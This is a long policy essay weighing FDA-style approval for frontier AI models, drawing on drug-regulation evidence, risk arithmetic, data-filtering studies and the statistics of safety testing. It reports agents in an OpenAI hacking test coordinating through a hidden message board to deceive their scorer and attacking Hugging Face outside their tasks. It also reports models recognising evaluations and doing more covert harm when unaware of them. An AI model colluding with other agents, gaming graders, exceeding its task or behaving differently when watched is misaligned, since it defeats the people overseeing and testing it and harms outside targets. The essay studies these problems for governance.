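In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that the FDA approved faster and later withdrew at about 56,000 years at most. The estimate of benefits depends on converting economic gains into health, so it is less solid than a count of patients. Still, it supports the critics' claim that delay does harm, and it suggests that a government can reduce that harm without abolishing approval.

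Deadlines also cause problems. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, found that the FDA approved a disproportionate number of drugs in the two months before its deadlines. He told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that these drugs were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved at a more measured pace. Withdrawals amounted to under 2% of FDA approvals between 1950 and 2011, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. Even a tripled rate may therefore be tolerable for medicines, but it would be much harder to accept for AI models whose parameters nobody can take back.

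The US lag behind other countries has since reversed. Companies submitted 70% of new drugs approved between 2014 and 2018 to the FDA first, according to *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays*. The agency's median review took 9.6 months, compared with 14.1 in Europe. The US lead was smaller for the most valuable drugs.

This comparison does not refute the critics, because every country in it requires approval and all of them may be too slow. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites 10 to 15 years from a drug's discovery to its registration, but the FDA's review takes less than one of those years. Companies spend the rest on research and trials, some of which a careful company would do anyway. Most of the delay from an AI regulator would likewise come from the tests it required, and developers could run some of those during training.

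### Why officials fear one mistake more

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake: approving a harmful product or holding back a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that it is foolish to reduce the first kind without counting the effect on the second. If faster approval caused hundreds of extra deaths but saved thousands of people, patients would be better off overall.

Officials have personal reasons to weigh the mistakes differently. Journalists can find the victims of a harmful drug, but people who die because a drug was delayed usually die of the disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said the agency could not find any congressional hearing that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. Hearings to criticise approvals were so common that his staff had stopped counting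 them.

Rewards can also slow approval. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for blocking thalidomide. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that favours less regulation, argues in *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* that her colleagues learned from her honours that they would get no credit for saving lives by approving drugs quickly.

Some people dispute that the pressure favours caution. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader told a Senate hearing that industry put vastly more pressure on the FDA than consumer groups did. Patients who know what they are missing can also fight delay. In 1988, more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA to demand experimental treatments for AIDS.

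An AI regulator would probably face strong pressure from both sides. If it approved a model that criminals then used to shut down hospitals, everyone would blame it. If it held up a model, the company would know exactly which product was delayed and could calculate its lost sales by the day, and customers could see foreign rivals using similar models. The regulator might therefore be more permissive than the FDA in ordinary years and much stricter after an accident.

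### How much delay a test can justify

An example shows what the two groups of critics disagree about. Suppose 1% of new models would each cause $1 trillion of harm if released, and a test catches half of them in time to prevent that harm. On average, testing one model prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, of harm. If each month of delay costs society $2 billion, the test is worth running as long as it delays the model by less than two and a half months.

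In general, the longest justified delay in months is p × c × H / B, where p is the share of models that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, H is the harm from one dangerous model, and B is the benefit lost per month of delay. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Average harm prevented per model | Longest justified delay |
|---|---|---|
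| None | $5 billion | 2.5 months |
| Only 0.1% of models are dangerous | $0.5 billion | About a week |
| The test catches 90% of dangerous models | $9 billion | 4.5 months |
| The test catches 10% of dangerous models | $1 billion | Two weeks |
| A month of delay costs $10 billion | $5 billion | Two weeks |
| A dangerous model causes $100 trillion of harm | $500 billion | 250 months |

The last row shows why people who fear extinction care so little about the cost of delay. If they are right about the stakes, even a poor test justifies a wait of more than 20 years, which would amount to a ban. Someone who thinks only one model in a thousand is dangerous, and would do at most $1 trillion in damage, would object to anything longer than AISI's quickest automated tests. Better drug statistics would not settle this disagreement, which is mostly about p and H for AI.

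The formula leaves out false alarms. If a test wrongly held back 5% of safe models for a year each, each mistake would cost $24 billion, or about $1.2 billion averaged over all models, and the justified delay would fall from 2.5 months to 1.9. The formula also leaves out harm that testing can't prevent, either because a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model or because the harm comes from a copy stolen before release. If 60% of the harm would happen anyway, testing would prevent only $2 billion of it and justify a delay of only one month.

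The objection that approval delays useful models is easy to overstate. Customers who are waiting for a new model still have the old one, so they lose only the improvement during the delay. A staged release reduces that loss further, because some people can start using the model early. But people who cannot get a new product may turn to something worse. Mulligan argues that studies of drug approval should count the untested remedies people take while they wait. The closest equivalent in AI would be a customer who gives up on a delayed model and downloads an open-weight one with no safeguards.

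### Small firms, general-purpose tools and free speech

Critics of approval also say that it protects large companies. A big developer can pay for lawyers and survive a long wait, but a start-up or a university laboratory may not be able to. Evidence from generic drugs, which are copies of off-patent medicines, supports part of this argument. Generic makers need FDA approval, and by 2015 the median wait had reached 42 months. At least a quarter of these markets had only one generic maker. Mulligan reports that a single generic sold for 6% less than the branded drug, while two competing generics sold for 48% less.

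A regulator could exempt small firms, for instance with a spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, but it would then miss any dangerous models those firms built. Charging large developers higher fees and testing small developers' models at public expense would help more, though a small firm would still lose money while it waited for approval.

Another objection is that regulators approve a drug for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, most of them harmless, and no regulator could examine them all. This is a strong objection to any plan to prove that a model is safe in general. It is much weaker if the regulator tests for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leaves particular uses to sector agencies, as in the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan.

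The free-speech objection is specific to American law. Language models produce text, and the First Amendment protects speech from government interference. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* suggests that requiring approval could be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts are especially suspicious of such bans. A regulator would surely struggle to defend refusing models because of the opinions they expressed, but it would have a better defence for refusing a model that could break into company networks unaided, since it would be restricting what the model does. The hardest cases would involve dangerous information, such as instructions for making a pathogen, which is both speech and a means of causing harm.

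The same critics favour voluntary tests, shared standards, quick responses to specific threats and early access for people who defend computer networks. This would avoid most of the delay, but a company could still release a model that had failed its tests.

### How far the objections apply to public reporting

Public reports can do even less to stop a company than pre-release evaluations, because they need not be tied to any decision. Evaluators who write them still depend on companies for access and compete with campaigners for money and staff. The burden-of-proof criticism applies whenever a report is reassuring. If officials read that current models cannot yet cause a certain catastrophe, they may relax and prepare too late for models that can. METR's conclusion that AI agents could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation has this drawback, even if it is correct.

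A report on overall danger avoids implying that a particular model has passed. It can also state that nobody knows how to rule out a danger, which a legislator could take as a reason for limits. The critics who want a ban on superintelligence also favour informing the public, but they would rather have leading experts warn plainly about extinction than publish technical scores that most people cannot interpret.

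Most objections to approval have little force against reporting. Nobody has to wait for an annual report before using a model, and evaluators can describe a general-purpose tool without judging all its uses. Small firms would spend some time answering questions, but they could keep selling their products. Free-speech law could still limit a government's power to make companies disclose information, though governments already commonly require warnings and financial reports.

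Evaluators who inform the public can also make both kinds of mistake. If they miss a danger, people may suffer harm they could have prepared for. If they exaggerate one, they may frighten people away from a useful tool or persuade legislators to pass a law that delays it. They too might learn to fear blame for a missed danger more than for a false alarm.

Gieringer wanted to replace drug approval with information, so that companies could sell unapproved drugs with a clear warning and patients could decide for themselves whether to take the risk. But he acknowledged that antibiotics might need stricter rules, because overuse breeds resistant germs that can infect people who never took the drug. The worst dangers from AI are similar, because a cyberattack or a loss of control can harm people who have never used a model. A warning can help them prepare or vote for stricter laws, but it does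 not let them opt out of the risk.

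## Whether the danger lies in single models

Approving AI models one at a time makes most sense if most of the danger comes from particular models, and if a regulator can find those models and measure what they might do. METR thinks this approach isn't enough, because too much of the danger arises before release. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, has examined whether a regulator could find and measure frontier models as the FDA does drugs.

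### What drug approval takes for granted

Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, listed the conditions that make approval workable for medicines and compared each with frontier AI.

A drug regulator can identify each product because a drug is a molecule, and the law defines when a company has made a new one. Every patient in a trial takes the same molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of people. An AI regulator would have to decide which models count as separate products. Its staff would overlook dangers if it counted too many models to review carefully, and some dangerous models would never reach it if it counted too few. Carpenter's example is low-rank adaptation, which takes little computing power because it changes a model by training a small add-on instead of the whole thing. Thousands of people could make add-ons for the same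 model, and the regulator would have to decide which were new products.

One reply is that AI testers don't need thousands of identical units because they look for the point at which a model fails, much as bank regulators run "stress tests" to see whether a bank would survive a deep recession. Carpenter accepts that this reduces the problem. But he knew of no financial regulator that required a stress test before a company could release a product, so somebody would still have to decide which results should stop a release.

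Frontier AI comes closer to meeting the condition that regulators know who the producers are. Every drug has a sponsor, a company that files the application and answers for the drug even if someone else discovered it. A few rich companies build most frontier models. They can afford to prepare applications, and a regulator could fine them. Supervising all the businesses that adapt and use their models would be much harder. Drug regulators have help with this, because doctors control who takes a drug and patients can sue. AI has no comparable profession between the developer and the user.

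Drug risks are also easier to estimate. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so an FDA reviewer knows where to look for it and can estimate how often it will occur. People who study AI disagree even about which harms are possible. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. Carpenter suspects that AI presents a worse problem, because it may cause harms that nobody has imagined.

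In a simple insurance model, the expected harm in a year is the average number of incidents multiplied by their average cost. Suppose a regulator records 20 AI incidents a year with an average cost of $5 million, or $100 million in all. If one incident in 10,000 would cost $1 trillion, the true average cost is about $105 million and the expected harm is $2.1 billion a year, 21 times the recorded total. A disaster of that size would happen about once every 500 years, so the regulator would probably never see one in its data.

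Carpenter recommends that people and AI models write detailed scenarios of what could go wrong, as armies do in war games, so that regulators at least know what to look for. He adds that a regulator should not impose the strictest possible rules just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

The remaining conditions are that a regulator can see companies develop and test their products. The FDA knows about drug trials through registration, but an AI developer can train and test a model on its own computers without telling anyone. Even in medicine, outsiders learn little about failed drugs, but a shelved drug does no harm. A model that fails its tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, still works, and someone could steal it or use it inside the company.

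The largest training runs use so much computing power, money and electricity that they are hard to hide completely. Carpenter hoped regulators might detect them this way, and that rival developers might watch one another. Both ideas depend on dangerous models remaining expensive to build.

Carpenter concluded that drug approval, simply copied, would suit frontier AI badly, but he wrote that readers should not take this as "an impossibility result". Doctors took a century or more to learn most of what can go wrong with most drugs, and AI might come to meet the conditions for such approval as the industry and its rules develop. Even a plain register would help, because if a government caught some developers working without registering, it would have a minimum figure for how common this was.

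Since Carpenter wrote in January 2024, development has become a little more visible, because some companies now give outside assessors access on terms the companies set. The product has probably become harder to define, because developers release new versions every few weeks.

### How a model changes after the verdict

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had launched K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. In October it released a successor, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes this model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training on text.

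The extra training had a large effect. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%. A regulator who had approved K3 in July because of its modest hacking ability would have learned very little about K3.1 Pro, which was built on the same base three months later.

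A model can also become more capable while its parameters stay the same. Users can connect it to a search engine or specialised software, or have many copies work together. Developers of closed models also change the filters and tools around a model after launch. Some of these changes make the model safer. For example, a developer who learns of a new jailbreak can block it for every user at once. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that developers lose much of this control when they publish the parameters.

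Moonshot therefore tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before publishing it. Its researchers had seen hacking ability rise steadily as they increased post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), they traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. They removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. A version of the model trained without this removal solved 90.5% of the tasks on the same test within three attempts.

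The removal doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved about four in five. It could probably still solve them because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further and may restore what the developer took out. How much work this takes depends on when the developer removed the material.

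Most developers make a model safer after its main training, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests or "unlearn" certain facts. Other people can usually reverse this within a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would resist this reversal for longer if its main training had never included the unwanted material.

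Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and screened the training text for biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program first searched for suspicious keywords. In some versions, a small AI model then checked part of the flagged text and restored the harmless documents. The strictest version removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Screening used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unscreened text.

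The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. A safeguard added after training helped against this, but none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

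The filter is less durable than the number of steps suggests. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text, and some attackers would lack the necessary skill.

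Maiwald and colleagues ran an experiment on models that learn patterns in proteins rather than human language. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This generally made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, especially the largest models, but left them about as good with other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability. Retraining cost more for larger models, but no more than about $80 even for the largest.

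Developers may be able to do better than filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also periodically trained the model to become worse at predicting such text. To restore the medical knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone. This is a big improvement, but retraining after filtering alone costs so little that a criminal group or a government could still easily afford 20 times as much.

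None of these experiments shows what it would cost to retrain K3.1 Pro. With nearly 3 trillion parameters, it is about 400 times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and retraining it would cost far more than $100. But Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training, so the model may retain security knowledge from the earlier stages. The 81% score is for the version Moonshot published, and versions that other people retrain could score higher.

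### Reviewing a model again

Supporters of approval can reply that any material change should trigger a new review, much as it does under the FDA's rules for medical software. K3.1 Pro would be an easy case, because Moonshot gave it a new name and announced the extra training. For smaller updates, a developer could rerun a short set of automated tests and apply for approval again if any score rose by more than an agreed amount.

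This would probably work for closed models, because their developers control every copy. It can't work for people who download an open model and change it, since the regulator would never hear from them. The regulator could instead judge an open model by what a determined user could turn it into. Before release, its testers would retrain the model, give it tools, and base the decision on the highest scores they reached. For K3.1 Pro, 90.5% would be a more cautious starting point than 81%.

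Such a review would be hard for any very capable open model to pass, and some developers would regard it as a ban. They could fairly object that it would also hurt defenders. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software for flaws, including old systems that get little attention from anyone else.

### Hundreds of agents and the attack on Hugging Face

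In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. Any regulator that reviews models at release would struggle to deal with such an attack, because it happened during testing and involved many agents.

On 8 July OpenAI began a large run of a hacking test called ExploitGym, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that it describes as highly persistent. Each agent was meant to work alone. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. In the process, they found a way to exchange messages.

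More than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Some had begun by asking for help with their own tasks, but larger projects soon formed, in which dozens or hundreds of agents looked for a general way to deceive the automated scorer. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that started with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

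The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined it, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their tasks. They were mostly trying to find out how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Much of this effort was unnecessary, because the agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer and, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

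METR warns that its account is incomplete. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long records of what individual agents did and thought. AI agents read most of this material for them and often made mistakes, so their counts are approximate, but these errors are very unlikely to change the overall picture of a large joint attack.

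Approving models at release would not have prevented the attack, and it isn't clear which model a regulator should have refused. Testing a single agent would also have missed much of the danger, since METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

Testing single models was still somewhat useful. METR's finding in June that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated was a warning of how it might behave when a task was impossible. A regulator with that result could have told OpenAI to keep its agents apart more securely and monitor them more closely. But that rule would have covered how OpenAI runs its tests, and would not have been part of a decision about whether customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol.

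### How acceptable models add up

Small risks add up across models just as they do across companies. Suppose a regulator holds every model to a 1% chance of ever causing a disaster. With fifty models, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The table gives the chance for other numbers of models and for a 0.1% limit.

| Number of models | Limit of 1% per model | Limit of 0.1% per model |
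|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

These figures assume that the risks are independent, so that a disaster from one model doesn't change the chance of a disaster from another. But models may share flaws, because developers use similar methods and may train their models on each other's outputs. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder.

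Flaws shared between models lower the chance of at least one disaster. If half of each model's 1% risk came from a single flaw common to all fifty, that chance would fall from 39% to about 23%. If all of it did, the chance would be 1%, but the flaw could make all fifty models fail at once.

The total could also be higher than the table suggests. The calculation treats each model separately, but agents running on different models can work together, as they did in July. One model may also supply knowledge that another lacks, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of two models that are safe only when they are not used together.

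A regulator could account for risks adding up across models by first setting a limit for the whole field. If the public would accept a 5% chance of disaster from fifty models, each model could have a limit of about 0.1%. But the regulator would have to know roughly how many models there were and how their risks overlapped, so it would need to assess the whole field to certify a single model. Measuring a risk that small would also be extremely difficult.

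### The marginal-risk standard

A developer or regulator can avoid estimating total danger by asking only how much a model adds to it, which is the model's marginal risk. Moonshot defended the release of K3.1 Pro this way, saying it did not want to publish a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that, according to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Constantin noted that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had an open model that scored 85.7% on the same test. Attackers therefore arguably gained little from K3.1 Pro.

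There is a good argument for judging a new model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, blocking the new one deprives honest users of it and hardly affects the attackers. This standard also prevents a regulator from blaming a model for information that anyone could find with a search engine. It is also practical, because testers can compare two models far more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster.

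Small permitted increases in risk can compound, because each approved model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule lets each release add up to 10% to the existing risk. If every release adds the full 10%, twelve releases multiply the risk by 1.1¹², or about 3.1. With one release a month, the risk triples in a year even though the regulator follows its own rule every time.

This calculation assumes that old models stay in use and that each new one adds to the danger. If attackers switch from an old model to a new one, the total danger may rise more slowly. It may even fall if defenders use the same models to repair their software faster than attackers can find flaws. Old open models can stay in use because nobody can retire all the copies, whereas developers can retire closed ones.

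Moonshot's reasoning has the same weakness. If every developer adopted it, an open model could have any level of hacking ability as long as closed models had reached that level three months earlier. The comparison also leaves out that a closed model's developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. An open model with the same skills therefore adds more danger than one would infer from the scores.

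A regulator could keep the benefits of the standard by measuring every release in a given year against the risk on 1 January and limiting the total increase for the year. If the limit were 20%, a developer whose model added 10% would use up about half of it. The regulator would then have to decide which developers got the rest, and the developers would certainly fight over it.

### Banks after 2008 and the cyberattacks of autumn 2026

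Bank supervisors faced a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. They mostly examined banks one at a time and checked that each had enough capital, the money from its owners that absorbs losses. Many banks met the standard while holding similar investments in mortgages. When prices fell, a bank could protect itself by selling those investments, but many banks sold together, which pushed prices down further and did great harm to the banks that still held them.

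After the crisis, governments kept supervising individual banks but also began to watch the financial system as a whole. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against the same hypothetical recession, and ten had to add a total of about $75 billion in capital. The United States later set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, and the Bank of England created its Financial Policy Committee. Under international rules, authorities can now make all banks hold more capital when lending grows too fast, and the banks whose failure would do the most damage must always hold extra.

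An AI regulator could combine the two uses of evaluations in a similar way. It would still review single models, but a regular assessment of the field would determine how strict the reviews were. If evaluators found that several models could now break into well-defended networks, for example, the regulator could require stronger safeguards from every developer, including those whose models had not changed.

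AI evaluators assessing the whole field would have much less information than bank regulators do. American regulators see hundreds or thousands of figures about each bank every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, according to Carpenter. Regulators can also add up losses in dollars. AI evaluators have no common unit for hacking ability and the risk of losing control of an agent, so their picture of the whole field would be rougher.

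When no single model is to blame, a rough picture of the overall danger may still be better than none. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the figures don't show how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around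 the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

A regulator could not have ended the rise in attacks by withdrawing one model, because the attackers could have switched to another. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only in late October, so that model cannot have started the rise. The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but otherwise not new. A tester might have found that none of the models involved made a new kind of attack possible, and the number of attacks would still have risen.

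Public warnings could have helped more. The Decoder reported that, after the tests of K3, AISI said the growing cyber abilities of open models created "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The National Cyber Security Centre thinks ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw, so an organisation that took the warning seriously in the summer had a good chance of protecting itself. Developers of closed models could also do more to stop people reselling access, but an assessor who certified only the model would not check how developers run their services.

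## Whether tests can show that a model is safe

A certificate needs more evidence than a warning, as AISI's results from Zero Energy show. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, AISI could be 95% confident that the model would succeed in at least 78% of similar ones. If the model had failed all 12 times, AISI could have been equally confident only that its success rate was below about 22%. That would not reassure a company with a similar network, because an attacker with a 22% chance per attempt would probably succeed within three attempts.

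### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a clean record shows. Suppose a model fails in a share p of its uses, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible failure rate is usually taken as the one at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

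(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million similar uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but nobody could know that from the trials alone.

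| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The trials also have to be independent, and in AI tests they often are not. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 100 runs on each of 30 tasks, and the model nearly always gets the same result when it repeats a task, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's tasks. The tester then has little more than 30 independent trials, and the highest plausible failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

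### Why a drug trial supports a firmer conclusion

Drug companies use the same rule when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular harm, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends testing a new drug on at least 1,500 people if it is meant for long-term use against a disease that is not life-threatening. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for a year. If none of the 1,500 suffers liver damage, the rate is probably below 1 in 500. But if the damage appears only after a year, just 100 people have taken the drug long enough to show it, and the rate could be as high as 3%.

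The FDA accepts that some of a drug's risks will become apparent only after approval, when thousands or millions of people take it. A trial with a given number of patients still supports a firmer conclusion than the same number of AI tests, mainly because the patients resemble the people who will later take the drug. The FDA asks companies to include very old people, people with other illnesses and people on other medicines, and to exclude people only for a clear medical reason. AI testers can't sample future uses as well, because customers keep finding new tasks for a model and connecting it to new tools.

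Researchers can also compare patients who took the drug with similar people who did not. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group to find out whether the drug caused more. Human uplift studies make a similar comparison for AI.

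Unlike drugs, AI models also face people who are trying to make them fail. An attacker who finds one request that gets past a model's safeguards can repeat it thousands of times or publish it, whereas one patient's rare bad reaction to a drug does not cause the same reaction in anyone else. The average failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse. To assess that risk, testers need to know whether a determined person can find any way past the safeguards.

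### Assumptions behind a verdict of safety

Developers often infer that a model is safe because it could not do certain dangerous tasks in testing. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the assumptions this inference depends on. The first is that testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. Experts may be able to anticipate the important ways criminals could use a model to cause harm, because they can study criminals' methods. This is much harder for a model acting on its own, which might find a method that no person has considered.

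The test tasks also have to represent the real danger. A failed test is reassuring only if a model would need to pass it to cause the harm. Suppose testers find that a model can't write a complicated attack program from scratch. That result shows little if an attacker could do the same damage by having the model combine existing programs.

Finally, testers have to bring out the model's full ability, or they will underestimate what it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

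To rule out misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. They may have an advantage if the developer gives them a version without safety training and lets them train it further. They lose most of this advantage if the developer publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them. To rule out harm from a model acting on its own, testers would have to find the true limit of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody yet knows how to show that testers have found it.

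Predicting the next model's abilities requires even more assumptions. Developers look for warning signs, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If a dangerous ability appears four months after its warning sign, a company that tests every six months may discover both at once. Barnett and Thiergart add that the two might appear at the same time, in which case testing more often would not help.

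They conclude that tests can establish what a model can do but not what it can't. This seems too strong for weak models. If a model still does badly after skilled testers have retrained it, and thousands of people have worked with its published parameters for a year without getting better results, it probably lacks the ability. But certifiers can seldom use this argument for the strongest models, because AISI has watched some of them take over a hardened network. For those models, certifiers have to base a verdict of safety on safeguards and on how the models tend to behave.

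Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts checking the justifications. Development would stop if the experts were not satisfied. Barnett and Thiergart think several of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a regulator who strictly applied their rule might halt a lot of frontier work.

### Days instead of weeks

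Short testing periods make it harder to show that a model is safe. Some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting days with a new model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Outside researchers often share a single connection to the model with capped usage, so they cannot run large tests before launch.

AISI finished its 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days by running several at once. At 15.4 hours a run, a tester who could run only one at a time would finish about seven in five days. If all seven failed, the model's true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 35%.

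Money is a smaller obstacle when the number of runs is small. At AISI's median cost of $168 a run, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Three million runs, enough to rule out a failure rate above one in a million, would cost about $500 million.

Good tasks can also be expensive. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. These flaws can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and governments compete to buy them. At those prices, 30 flaws would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, before the cost of running any models, and would provide only 30 independent tasks.

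Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short deadlines and limited access because they depend on companies' consent. A law could fix this by giving testers a minimum amount of time and computing power, but it would not fix the problems with assumptions.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports results from the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

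This finding shows how often the model considered the possibility, but not that the model believed it or changed its behaviour as a result. Anthropic's own investigation went further by using tools that examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. But Anthropic said little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the results for the effect.

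Evaluation awareness is hard to track because different measures can move in opposite directions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting only these mentions would have suggested that evaluation awareness was falling. The news site Forkast reported a similar fall in how often OpenAI's models mentioned alignment tests, from 43% of samples for an early version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol may or may not have recognised fewer tests.

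Researchers also disagree about whether models' awareness of being tested makes them look safer than they are. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks it does. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) describes experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers removed the models' awareness of the test and less when they increased it.

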